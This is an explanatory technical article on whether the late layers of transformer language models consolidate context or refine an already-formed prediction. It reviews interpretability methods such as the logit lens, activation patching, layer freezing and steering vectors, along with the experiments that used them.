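# Do the Late Layers of Transformer Language Models Consolidate Context?

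## How a transformer's layers turn context into a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text. It computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, 32 in many of the open models that researchers study and 96 in GPT-3. All the layers share one design, but each has its own weights. Training sets those weights and so determines what each layer does. The model's designers don't decide in advance that, for example, layer 5 will handle grammar or layer 30 will refine the answer.

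So researchers have had to find out by experiment what the different layers do. A common view is that the early and middle layers gather information from the surrounding text into the current token's representation, and the late layers then consolidate it, meaning that they process further what has already been gathered and settle the prediction. The late layers are the last third of the stack (roughly layers 22 to 32 of 32), though some studies put the boundary at the halfway mark. Part of this view follows from the architecture and would hold for any weights, while the rest is a finding about particular trained models. Telling the two apart requires some technical background.

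### The residual stream

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) gave three 32-layer models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?" They put one worked example before each question so that the model would reply with only the city's name. A model first splits a prompt into tokens, the units of text it works on. Common words are usually one token and rarer ones several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). If, for simplicity, we treat each word of the question as one token and the question mark as another, then "Italy" is the source position, where the decisive information appears, and the question mark is the answer position, from which the model predicts the reply.

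A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which in Mistral-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers (the figures for this model come from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025)). At the start, the vector at the question mark contains no information about Italy or capitals. After 32 layers, it has to give a high probability for "Rome".

Layers change this vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for the running total. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once for each of its two steps, so a 32-layer model makes 64 additions at every token. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, stresses that every earlier output enters the total with a fixed weight of one. A layer receives only the sum, so it cannot pick out layer 12's output. That output stays in the sum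 unless a later layer cancels it.

### Attention and the feed-forward step

Write $h_i^l$ for the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^0$ for the starting vector. Apart from the labelling, the updates are those in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

$$a_i^l = \mathrm{Attention}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1^{l-1}), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l-1})\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l$$

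$$m_i^l = \mathrm{FeedForward}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_i^l)\big), \qquad h_i^l = \hat{h}_i^l + m_i^l$$

The attention step takes in the vectors of all tokens up to and including the current one. It consists of several heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Mistral-7B. A head computes a "query" from the current token's vector and a "key" from each token it can see, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. With $x_j$ for the normalised vector at token $j$, the head then adds the following to the stream, in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

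$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The attention weights determine which tokens a head draws on, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and where in the residual stream it writes the result.

The condition $j \le i$ prevents a token's vector from using information from later tokens. The vector at "capital" therefore contains no information from "Italy" at any layer, and the model can combine the two only at "Italy" or at the question mark.

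The feed-forward step, by contrast, works on one token's vector alone. In Mistral-7B it expands the vector's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, passes them through a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. Ferrando and colleagues mention a popular view of this step as a memory, in which certain patterns in the vector switch on certain stored outputs. If the vector at some position already combines "capital" with "Italy", a feed-forward step may add "Rome". But it cannot bring in "Italy" from another position, because only attention moves information between tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) builds its whole analysis on this point. Without attention, the model could predict only what tends to follow a question mark.

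"Norm" in the equations rescales a vector to a standard size. Early transformers rescaled the output of each step. Current ones mostly use pre-normalisation, which rescales a copy of the stream before each step uses it and leaves the stream itself unchanged. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as standard in modern models and argue that it lets the stream grow until each new layer has less effect. This may be part of the reason late layers change the representation so little.

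After the last layer comes the output step. One more normalisation and one more matrix turn $h_i^{32}$ into a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{32})\, W_{\mathrm{out}}\big)$$

The model makes a prediction at every position. At "of" it predicts what follows "What is the capital of", and at "Italy" it predicts what follows "What is the capital of Italy". A user sees only the prediction at the end of the prompt. The system picks a token from that prediction, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

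Some of the newest models depart from this plan. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, lets its layers draw unequally on the outputs of earlier layers. It also replaces ordinary attention in 69 of its 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a variant that needs less compute, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path. Results from Llama or Mistral models may not carry over to these newer models.

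### Two uses of one hidden state

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz start by observing that it has two uses. The next layer processes it at the same position to help predict the next token, and attention at later positions takes information from it.

The information that helps predict the next token can differ from the information that later positions need. At "Italy", the next token is a question mark, and the name of the capital doesn't help predict it. But "Italy" comes after "capital of", so the model could work out "Rome" there, and attention could carry it to the answer position. Training could encourage this because the error signals from later predictions also flow back through attention into earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues call this part of the training signal "pre-cached", and the part from the token's own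 prediction "direct".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much pre-cached information matters by training models without it. In an artificial task, each answer was a sum of sines of ten earlier inputs. A normal two-layer transformer learned to compute each sine when its input arrived and store it for later, with an error of 0.0074. Without the training signal from later positions, the error was 1.26, the same as always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2 and became noticeable in the larger Pythia 2.8B. At least in small models, later positions seem to use mostly information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions.

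At layer $l$, a later token can also read only what the model computed at earlier tokens before layer $l$, and training cannot change this. For example, when layer 20 runs at the question mark, it reads the output of layer 19 at "Italy". Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, regard this as wasteful because a model that generates text one token at a time has already finished all the layers at the earlier tokens.

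In a 32-layer model, no other token can use what layer 32 adds at "Italy", because there is no layer 33. What layer 31 adds there can reach other tokens only through layer 32. The architecture therefore largely limits the last layers to influencing their own token's prediction. If an experiment finds that later tokens don't depend on what the very last layers add at earlier tokens, that result partly reflects the architecture.

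### Four ways to look inside

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the state after an intermediate layer, giving the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Applying it at the question mark after each of the 32 layers gives 32 provisional predictions, which show where "Rome" first becomes the top prediction. The state may also contain information that the output step can't decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces a version with a learned correction for each layer.

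Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run to test whether the output changes. To patch the Italy prompt, one runs "What is the capital of France?", saves the state at "France" after some layer, then runs the Italy prompt with that state substituted at "Italy" after the same layer. If the answer changes to "Paris", later tokens were still getting the country from that position at that depth. If it stays "Rome", they already had the country or were getting it some other way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this to setting activations to zero, which disrupts everything the activation carried. However, a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both of these ask for a capital, so the swap can't show where the model handles "capital".

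Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the lens's top-ranked word differs from the answer that patching produces. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens applied to the state at "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. But when they moved that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

Layer skipping runs the model with one layer left out, by setting $h_i^l := h_i^{l-1}$. The later layers still run, but their input lacks the skipped layer's attention and MLP outputs, so the damage combines the loss of that layer's own contribution with any disruption to the layers after it. Csordás and colleagues also skip a layer at the earlier tokens only and measure the effect on later ones, which separates a hidden state's use by later tokens from its use in predicting the token that follows it.

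KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal. Suppose the final prediction, $P$, gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens together 0.1, while the logit lens prediction at layer 20, $Q$, gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Researchers plot it layer by layer to see how fast the provisional predictions approach the final one.

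### Three claims under one word

Talk of "consolidation" tends to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz mainly argue that late layers take little information from other tokens, and they test this by altering what those layers can read. Their claim is about the attention step and leaves open what the feed-forward steps do. For example, by layer 22 the vector at the question mark might hold "capital" and "Italy" but no trace of "Rome", and late feed-forward steps might then supply the city from their weights. The late layers of that model would read almost nothing from other tokens, but they would still be producing the answer rather than just refining it.

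Refinement is instead a claim about the prediction, that the stream already favours roughly the right candidates when the late layers begin and these layers adjust the probabilities. Csordás and colleagues reach this conclusion about the second half of the models they study. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, had earlier relayed a stronger version, in which the last layers often barely update the stream and mostly pass along a prediction that is already fixed. But a layer can also refine a nearly complete prediction by reading the context. For example, a late attention head might attend to the worked example that precedes each capital question, detect that the expected reply is a bare name, and move probability from "The" (as in "The capital of Italy is…") to "Rome".

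A third claim is that this division of labour limits what a model can integrate: if only the first two thirds of the layers bring in context, a task that needs more rounds of reading than those layers provide will fail. This is the claim that matters in practice, and neither of the other two implies it. For example, naming the capital of Italy requires one relation and one country. If the answer position has both by layer 20, the late layers can stop bringing in context without affecting the answer.

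A transformer's depth could limit it even without such a division between early and late layers. Fan and colleagues gave transformers a list of 100 moves and turns on a small grid and asked for the final position. The effect of each move depends on the direction set by earlier turns, and each time the model updates its record of the position, the new record is one layer higher, so a model that updates step by step runs out of layers. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a variant whose lower layers could read the higher-layer states of earlier tokens reached 100%. The standard model's lower layers can't read those states, and this would still limit it even if its late layers read from other tokens as much as its early ones do.

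## The view that context is gathered first and consolidated later

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz named this view and were the first to test it broadly. They altered the hidden states of earlier tokens from various layers upward and checked whether the answers got worse. Besides the capital questions, they gave Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer. They also had the models summarise 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

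These models did very badly on a fourth task, single-digit sums such as "1+2+3=". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore gave it to Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, but even Llemma solved only about 80% of the sums with two numbers and half of those with three. None of the models received extra training, so they could not adapt to the tampering.

### What each manipulation isolates

The harshest manipulation replaces the hidden state of every earlier token after some layer $k$ with random numbers, rescaled to the vector's original length. A variant, shuffling, keeps the original numbers but puts them in a random order within the vector. Both destroy the information in those states, so the layers above $k$ can't use it. If the model still answers "Rome", the vector at the question mark must already have held everything the model needed from the earlier tokens by layer $k$.

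A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Attention weights always sum to one, so a late head always has to read from somewhere. A head that used to read something harmless now adds noise to the current token's vector, which can make the answer wrong even if the model had all the information it needed.

Freezing is gentler. It stops the processing of earlier tokens after layer $k$ but keeps their content. With $n$ for the current token,

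$$h_j^l := h_j^k \quad \text{for all } j < n \text{ and } l > k.$$

If $k$ is 16, layer 30 applies its own attention matrices to layer 16's representation of "Italy". Freezing therefore tests whether earlier tokens need to be processed by the upper layers, while still letting the current token attend to those tokens.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also used activation patching to swap "Italy" for "France", one layer at a time. In another experiment, they skipped the attention step in every layer from a chosen layer upward, leaving only the feed-forward steps. This looks like the most direct test of whether late layers need attention, although it also stops the current token from attending to itself and to the first token, which receives most of the attention weight in many heads.

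### What the models withstood

The table gives the point from which each manipulation left performance at or near that of the untouched model. All four models have 32 layers.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Random or shuffled states | Skipped attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | about layer 15 | about layers 20–25 | about layers 20–25 |
| Sums | Llemma | layer 16 | last 10% of layers | never (chance level) |
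| SQuAD | Llama2 | about layer 20 | layers 25–27 | layer 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | layer 25 | never fully | never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral | layer 30 | never fully | never fully |

The results on capitals support the view most strongly. All three models withstood freezing of about the top half of their layers and noise in about the top 30%. Accuracy changed abruptly at a critical layer. The models performed almost at chance when the intervention was below it, and recovered most of their accuracy when it was just above. The critical layer ranged from 8 (Llama2 with freezing) to 25 (Yi with shuffling). The swap produced an equally clear break, with the models answering "Paris" when it was made below the top third of the layers and "Rome" when it was made within the top third.

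The other tasks fit this view less well. SQuAD depends on context far more than recalling a capital does, because the model has to find its answer in the paragraph. Mistral matched its SQuAD baseline only when freezing began after layer 30 of 32, which leaves almost nothing to freeze. Llama2 roughly matched its baseline when freezing began at about layer 20, and its scores even rose slightly above it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't explain why two models of the same depth and similar size differ so much. With noise in place of the earlier states, Mistral and Yi both improved sharply somewhere between layers 15 and 23, but they never fully recovered.

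Freezing about the last 30% of the layers did not lower Llama2's score on the news summaries and lowered Mistral's only slightly. Noise lowered both models' scores substantially.

Skipping attention reduced Llemma's arithmetic to chance wherever the skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention throughout because every token in a sum is critical. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *All for One*, where they removed as much of Llama-3-8B's attention as they could while it added three numbers. In the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other sums containing the same token, so that no position received information about the rest of the sum. The final token could then attend to the others in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero). After that, it could attend only to itself and the beginning-of-text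 token.

The pruned model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. The correct answer became clear in the logit lens only around layer 24. The three numbers had therefore reached the final token by layer 16, and several more layers processed them there without reading from the earlier tokens again, as the view predicts.

When Mamidanna and colleagues also removed attention to the opening marker, performance collapsed. Skipping attention altogether removes attention to the marker too, so this loss could explain Llemma's failure even if the model didn't need to reread the digits. But Mamidanna and colleagues tested a different model, and the explanation would also have to account for why skipping attention didn't cause the same failure on the capitals.

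Short sums are also an easy case. The pruned model failed on almost all word problems and Python programs. Those failures aren't evidence against the view, because the pruning also disabled most of the first 15 layers, where the model might need to work out what the text means.

### A switch two-thirds of the way up

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main task has 144 prompts such as "Two months from January is", one for each pairing of a month with an interval of one to twelve months. They took whichever of the twelve months a model scored highest as its answer. By this measure, Llama was right 95% of the time, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

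Their tool was the steering vector. To push "January" towards "February" at layer $l$, they averaged the layer-$l$ states at "January" over all the prompts that contain it, did the same for "February", and took the difference:

$$v^l(\alpha \to \alpha') = \mathbb{E}\big[h^l \mid \alpha'\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^l \mid \alpha\big].$$

They then added this vector to the state at "January" and let the model continue. In the example, the right answer should change from March to April. In separate runs, they steered the interval ("Two") the same way. They also steered the final token, "is". To get that vector, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and subtracted one group's average final-token state from another's.

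To measure the effect, they computed how far the preference between the old answer $\gamma$ and the new answer $\gamma'$ moved, with $z$ for a month's score:

$$C = \big[z_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - z_{\text{after}}(\gamma)\big] - \big[z_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - z_{\text{before}}(\gamma)\big].$$

If March leads April by 5 before steering and trails it by 3 afterwards, $C$ is 8. A value of zero means steering made no difference.

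Steering the month or the interval worked only in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while steering the final token worked in the last third. The same switch appeared when Haim and McNamee asked about days of the week and hours of the clock, and its position varied by no more than 2.5% of the model's depth across the three tasks.

Some of this pattern would appear in any transformer. At the top, changing an input token's vector can't affect the answer, while changing the final token's vector must. At the bottom, "is" has the same vector in every prompt, so there is no difference to add. The two curves therefore had to cross somewhere. Haim and McNamee found that they cross sharply, and at about the same depth in each task.

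Their prompts also rule out an alternative explanation that the capitals experiment leaves open. When swapping "Italy" at a late layer doesn't change the answer, information about the country may already have moved to a position between "Italy" and the answer, and the answer position may still be reading it from there. In their prompts, "is" comes directly after the month, so there is no position in between. If changing the month no longer affects the answer, "is" already has the information it needs from that token. The depth at which this happens may still depend on the task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) places the transfer from source position to answer position in Llama-3.1-8B at 79% of depth.

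Haim and McNamee then asked which property of the late states controls the prediction. Adding a steering vector changes both a state's direction and its length, or norm, so they gave each state the direction of the target average while keeping its original norm. At the final token, this still changed the answer in the late layers. Changing only the norm had no effect at any layer.

Ordinary text gave a similar result. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the angle between two tokens' late-layer states tended to increase with the KL divergence between their predictions. This relation did not appear in the early layers, or when the words were in random order.

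Haim and McNamee suggest that the direction decides which candidates score highest, while the norm makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. At the top of these models, the norm can't do that, because the last normalisation removes it before the output step. So direction matters there partly because of the architecture. More strangely, changing only the direction of the month or interval had little effect even in the early layers. Attention reads normalised vectors, so one would expect direction to matter there too, and Haim and McNamee offer no mechanism for this result.

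### The critical window

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model can recall a fact or do a small calculation. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied a task in which one part of the text changes the meaning of another. For example, a prompt might contain "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." followed by a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature or, in a second version, a financial institution. A model had to get both versions right. The researchers added unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to make the task harder.

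In Gemma 2 9B, blocking all attention to the fishing-rod sentence in five layers at a time lowered accuracy when those layers were in the first half of the model and had no effect when they were in the second. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half. The logit lens showed successful and failed runs beginning to differ around layer 20, close to the middle.

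Lepori and colleagues use the term "critical window" for the layers in which information from the rest of the text reaches the question. They found similar patterns in tests on renamed capital cities and on the gender of people in various professions, and they also found them in Llama 2 13B. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the window ended around layer 10 of 26, so it seems to end at a certain fraction of a model's depth rather than after a fixed number of layers.

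A model can make errors if its tokens stop gathering context halfway up the layers. Later layers may resolve "bank" to mean a riverbank, but by then the tokens in the question can no longer take in that information. To test this, Lepori and colleagues took the state at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, which raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. They chose the best pair of layers separately for each question, which inflates the gain, but a similar search with random changes to the state helped far less. The division between gathering and consolidating thus seems to cause errors, at least in prompts that they designed to be difficult.

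However, blocking attention to the fishing-rod sentence doesn't block attention to "bank", whose representation may contain the relevant information from that sentence by the middle layers. The question's tokens could still get that information from "bank" in much later layers. Attention to "bank" does peak in the middle layers, but Lepori and colleagues call this measure coarse and correlational.

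Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to measure directly how much other tokens contribute at each layer. For errors on standard benchmarks, they took the difference in score between the wrong token the model chose and a correct alternative. They traced this difference back through the network, assigning each hidden state a share of it. At the final position, they separated contributions from other tokens, contributions from the opening token, and a remainder that they attribute to the position itself.

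In 23 errors by Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, other tokens contributed most in the middle layers, at about 0.51 of the total excluding the opening token. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a peak in context integration. But the position's own share fell from 0.73 in the early layers to between 0.49 and 0.51 in both the middle and late layers, so other tokens must still account for about half in the late layers. Their contribution also changed most abruptly near the top, typically around layers 23 and 24. These figures are good evidence that context matters more in the middle layers than in the early ones, but they show hardly any decline after that.

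### Whether late layers stop reading

Freezing earlier tokens disrupts models less than the other manipulations do, but it also provides the least evidence about when the current token stops using information from them. Suppose a model still answers "Rome" when its earlier tokens are frozen from layer 16 onward. Then "Italy" needed no processing above layer 16, but the question mark could still have retrieved the country from the frozen state at layer 17, 25 or 30. Csordás and colleagues' finding that upper layers at earlier tokens have little effect on later predictions is also compatible with such late retrieval.

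Some systems depend on this distinction. *SwiftKV* (2024) uses the output of a single lower layer to compute what later layers read at earlier tokens. According to *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does something similar, and the whole model is trained that way. In both designs, the late layers still attend to the prompt, even though its tokens skip most of the processing above the lower layers.

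Johnston and Smith tested freezing on long prompts. In Qwen3-8B they ran the first 13 of 36 layers normally and froze all but the last 4,096 tokens of the prompt from there on. They then asked for details hidden in the frozen part, and the model found 44.0% of them. Next they replaced each frozen state with a prediction of what the later layer would normally have received:

$$\hat{x}_l = A_l\, x_{13} + b_l.$$

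Here $x_{13}$ is the state after the first 13 layers. Johnston and Smith fitted the matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ once for each later layer, using other text. Retrieval rose to 93.7%.

The formula works on one token at a time, so it can't add information from the rest of the text. The frozen states must already have contained the details, but in a form that the later layers couldn't use well. When a model fails under freezing, as Mistral did on SQuAD, the cause may therefore be this mismatch in form rather than a need for further processing.

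The experiment also shows that layers above the 13th were reading the prompt. The two versions differ only in what is available to those layers at earlier positions, so retrieval couldn't have risen by 50 points if the layers had read nothing there. These 23 layers include the middle of the model, so the result doesn't show how much of the reading happens in the last third. The problem wouldn't have shown up in average prediction error, because most words in a long document don't depend on a detail thousands of tokens back. On words that the model couldn't copy from earlier text, the two versions differed by only 0.019 nats per token, and plain freezing did slightly better.

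Llemma's results allow a similar inference. Freezing at layer 16 did no harm, but noise did until the last 10% of the layers. So layers well above 16 must have been taking in something from earlier positions, although it may have been only the usual contribution of the opening token.

A better test is to block late layers' access to particular tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for trigger words that make a model change language. Blocking access to the triggers in the late layers alone had no effect.

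*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports on versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned so that the answer's tokens could read the full prompt only in the lower layers. Above a cutoff, these tokens could see only each other and the prompt's opening marker. With the cutoff at layer 24 of 32, the model averaged 51.2 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a model fine-tuned with full access. The average fell to 49.9 with the cutoff at layer 20 and to 45.4 at layer 16.

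This is the strongest evidence that the last quarter of a model can do without the prompt, and it extends to tasks that depend heavily on context. In a separate experiment with lighter fine-tuning, a model with the cutoff at layer 24 found 99.6% of details hidden in long texts, compared with 88.8% at layer 16. But with the cutoff at 24, the score for following instructions fell from 36.1 to 33.9, while the score for knowledge rose slightly. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to do in lower layers what they used to do higher up, so an ordinary Llama may still read the prompt in its late layers.

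Oh and colleagues also removed the late layers' access to the rest of the answer, so that above layer 24 each token could attend only to itself and the opening marker. The average score dropped from 51.2 to 47.2, with losses in all five task categories. The model had learned to do without the prompt in its last quarter, but those layers were still using context from the words it had just written.

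## The view that late layers refine a prediction already formed

The experiments on consolidation mostly test where late layers get their information. Other researchers have tracked how the prediction changes from layer to layer. They hold that a model usually has a rough prediction well before the final layer, and that the late layers mainly adjust the probabilities. This view dates from 2020, when two studies decoded predictions from the intermediate layers of models that would now be considered small.

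### The first evidence

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens that year in *interpreting GPT* and tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. In the earliest layers, the provisional predictions were sometimes nonsense and sometimes just words of the right grammatical type. By the middle layers, they were usually what the post calls a "pretty good guess". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top candidate was first "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") and later "oregressive".

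Nostalgebraist gave two reasons for the gradual change. A layer adds to the residual stream, so it can easily leave most of the stream as it was. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.1 for ten weights of 0.1, so training favours many small changes over one large one.

One of the post's examples doesn't fit the pattern. The prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. As far as the lens can show, late layers supplied this answer rather than adjusting it.

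Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied a similar test to 4,000 pieces of text, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. About a third of the model's final predictions already ranked first in the bottom few layers. That share grew rapidly from layer 10, as did the probability of the final prediction. So for many tokens, the final prediction first ranked top only in roughly the last third of the layers.

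Geva and colleagues also examined how each feed-forward step changes the prediction. The top candidate usually stayed the same, even when another token scored highest in the step's own output. When it changed, the new top candidate was rarely the token that scored highest in the step's output. Suppose the stream gives Rome, Milan and Paris scores of 3, 2.5 and 0, and the feed-forward step adds −2, 1 and 2. The totals are 1, 3.5 and 2, so Milan becomes the top candidate although it ranked first in neither the stream nor the step's output. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the step acts as a veto on the leading candidate.

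They then read through 100 cases in which the last layer had produced such a compromise. In 34 of them, the new word was related to the old one, as when "later" became "earlier". In the other 66, it was distant in meaning, as when "people" became "same". Such a change is hard to call fine-tuning, so even this early study found that the last layer sometimes overturned the prediction.

### What a refinement can change

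A refinement can change the probabilities a great deal without changing the top candidate. In an invented example with only three tokens, the logit lens gives Rome, Milan and Paris scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 after layer 24, and the remaining layers change them to 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Softmax turns the first set into probabilities of 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%, and the second into 92.6%, 4.6% and 2.8%. Paris loses most of its probability although its score hasn't changed, because the three probabilities must add up to one.

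These late layers make no difference if the system always picks the most likely token, but if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, they cut the chance of a wrong city from 45% to 7%. The measured effect also depends on the metric, since counting changes in the top token would show no effect here, while the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.36.

### Why training might produce gradual refinement

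Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical argument for expecting refinement. They studied residual networks for image recognition, in which each block adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does.

Let $F_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream, so that $h^l = h^{l-1} + F_l$. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss from applying the output step directly to state $h$. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss after layer $l$ from the loss before it:

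$$\mathcal{L}(h^l) = \mathcal{L}(h^{l-1}) + F_l \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h^{l-1}) + O(\|F_l\|^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The middle term is therefore negative when the layer's output points at least partly the other way. Repeating the expansion from layer $k$ up to the last layer, $N$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h^N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h^k) + \sum_{l=k+1}^{N} F_l \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h^{l-1}).$$

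Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do this by making every term in the sum negative, so that each layer improves the prediction a little, an idea called iterative inference.

The approximation holds only for small updates, as the capitals example shows. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is each token's probability, minus one for the correct token. If Rome is correct, the gradient is −0.45 for Rome and 0.33 and 0.12 for the other two tokens. The scores change by 2.0, −0.5 and 0, so the first-order term predicts that the loss will fall by 1.07. But the loss starts at only 0.60, and it actually falls by 0.53. If the changes were a tenth as large, the predicted fall would be 0.107 and the actual fall 0.100.

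The argument also doesn't require every layer to help immediately. A layer could raise the provisional loss while preparing something that a later layer needs, and training would still favor this if it lowered the final loss. Measurements are needed to determine whether real layers mostly reduce the provisional loss.

In image networks, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that they do, especially in the higher blocks, where the updates were also small compared with the running total. The last five blocks mattered mainly for borderline images, whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10%. These blocks barely changed overall accuracy, but each corrected a good share of the borderline errors that remained.

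*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same test on a language model, Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, where 1 would mean perfect alignment, but this is still far more than chance would produce. Each vector covers a whole passage and contains over eight million numbers, and random vectors of that length typically have cosines below 0.001 in magnitude.

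This is good evidence that layers tend to improve the provisional prediction. But a cosine of 0.05 means only a twentieth of the update's length lies along the gradient. The rest might be preparing information for higher layers or for later tokens. And since the pattern holds at every layer, it doesn't show that refinement is specific to the late ones.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This complicates the view that layers make small improvements that add up.

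### Skipping and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what the late layers do. Their 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either skipped a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones so that, for instance, layer 13 ran before layer 12. Then they compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of varied text.

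The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy (how often the most likely token is the right one) without retraining. That range can't include the first layer, because skipping it ruined every model and left the probabilities spread over many tokens. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one. This suggests that the order of neighbouring middle layers matters little, as expected if each makes its own small addition to a shared total.

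The last layers were more sensitive than the middle ones. In some models, swapping the final two layers was about as destructive as removing the first layer, though the predictions of GPT-2 models mostly stayed the same.

### Four proposed stages

To explain why the two ends are sensitive and the middle is not, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
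|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning in context | Word senses are easiest to decode near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, logit lens predictions approach the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and unlikely candidates | Token-suppressing neurons multiply near the top |

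For the second stage, they trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's hidden states whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The logit lens predictions in those middle layers were still very uncertain, so the models seem to encode what a word means in context before they use that meaning to make a prediction.

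The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from individual neurons in the feed-forward steps. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward step computes. Each has a fixed output vector $w$, which the step adds to the stream in proportion to how active the neuron is. Multiplying $w$ by the output matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ shows how the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. Lad and colleagues call it a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a small group of tokens and hardly affects the rest, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers the scores of a small group.

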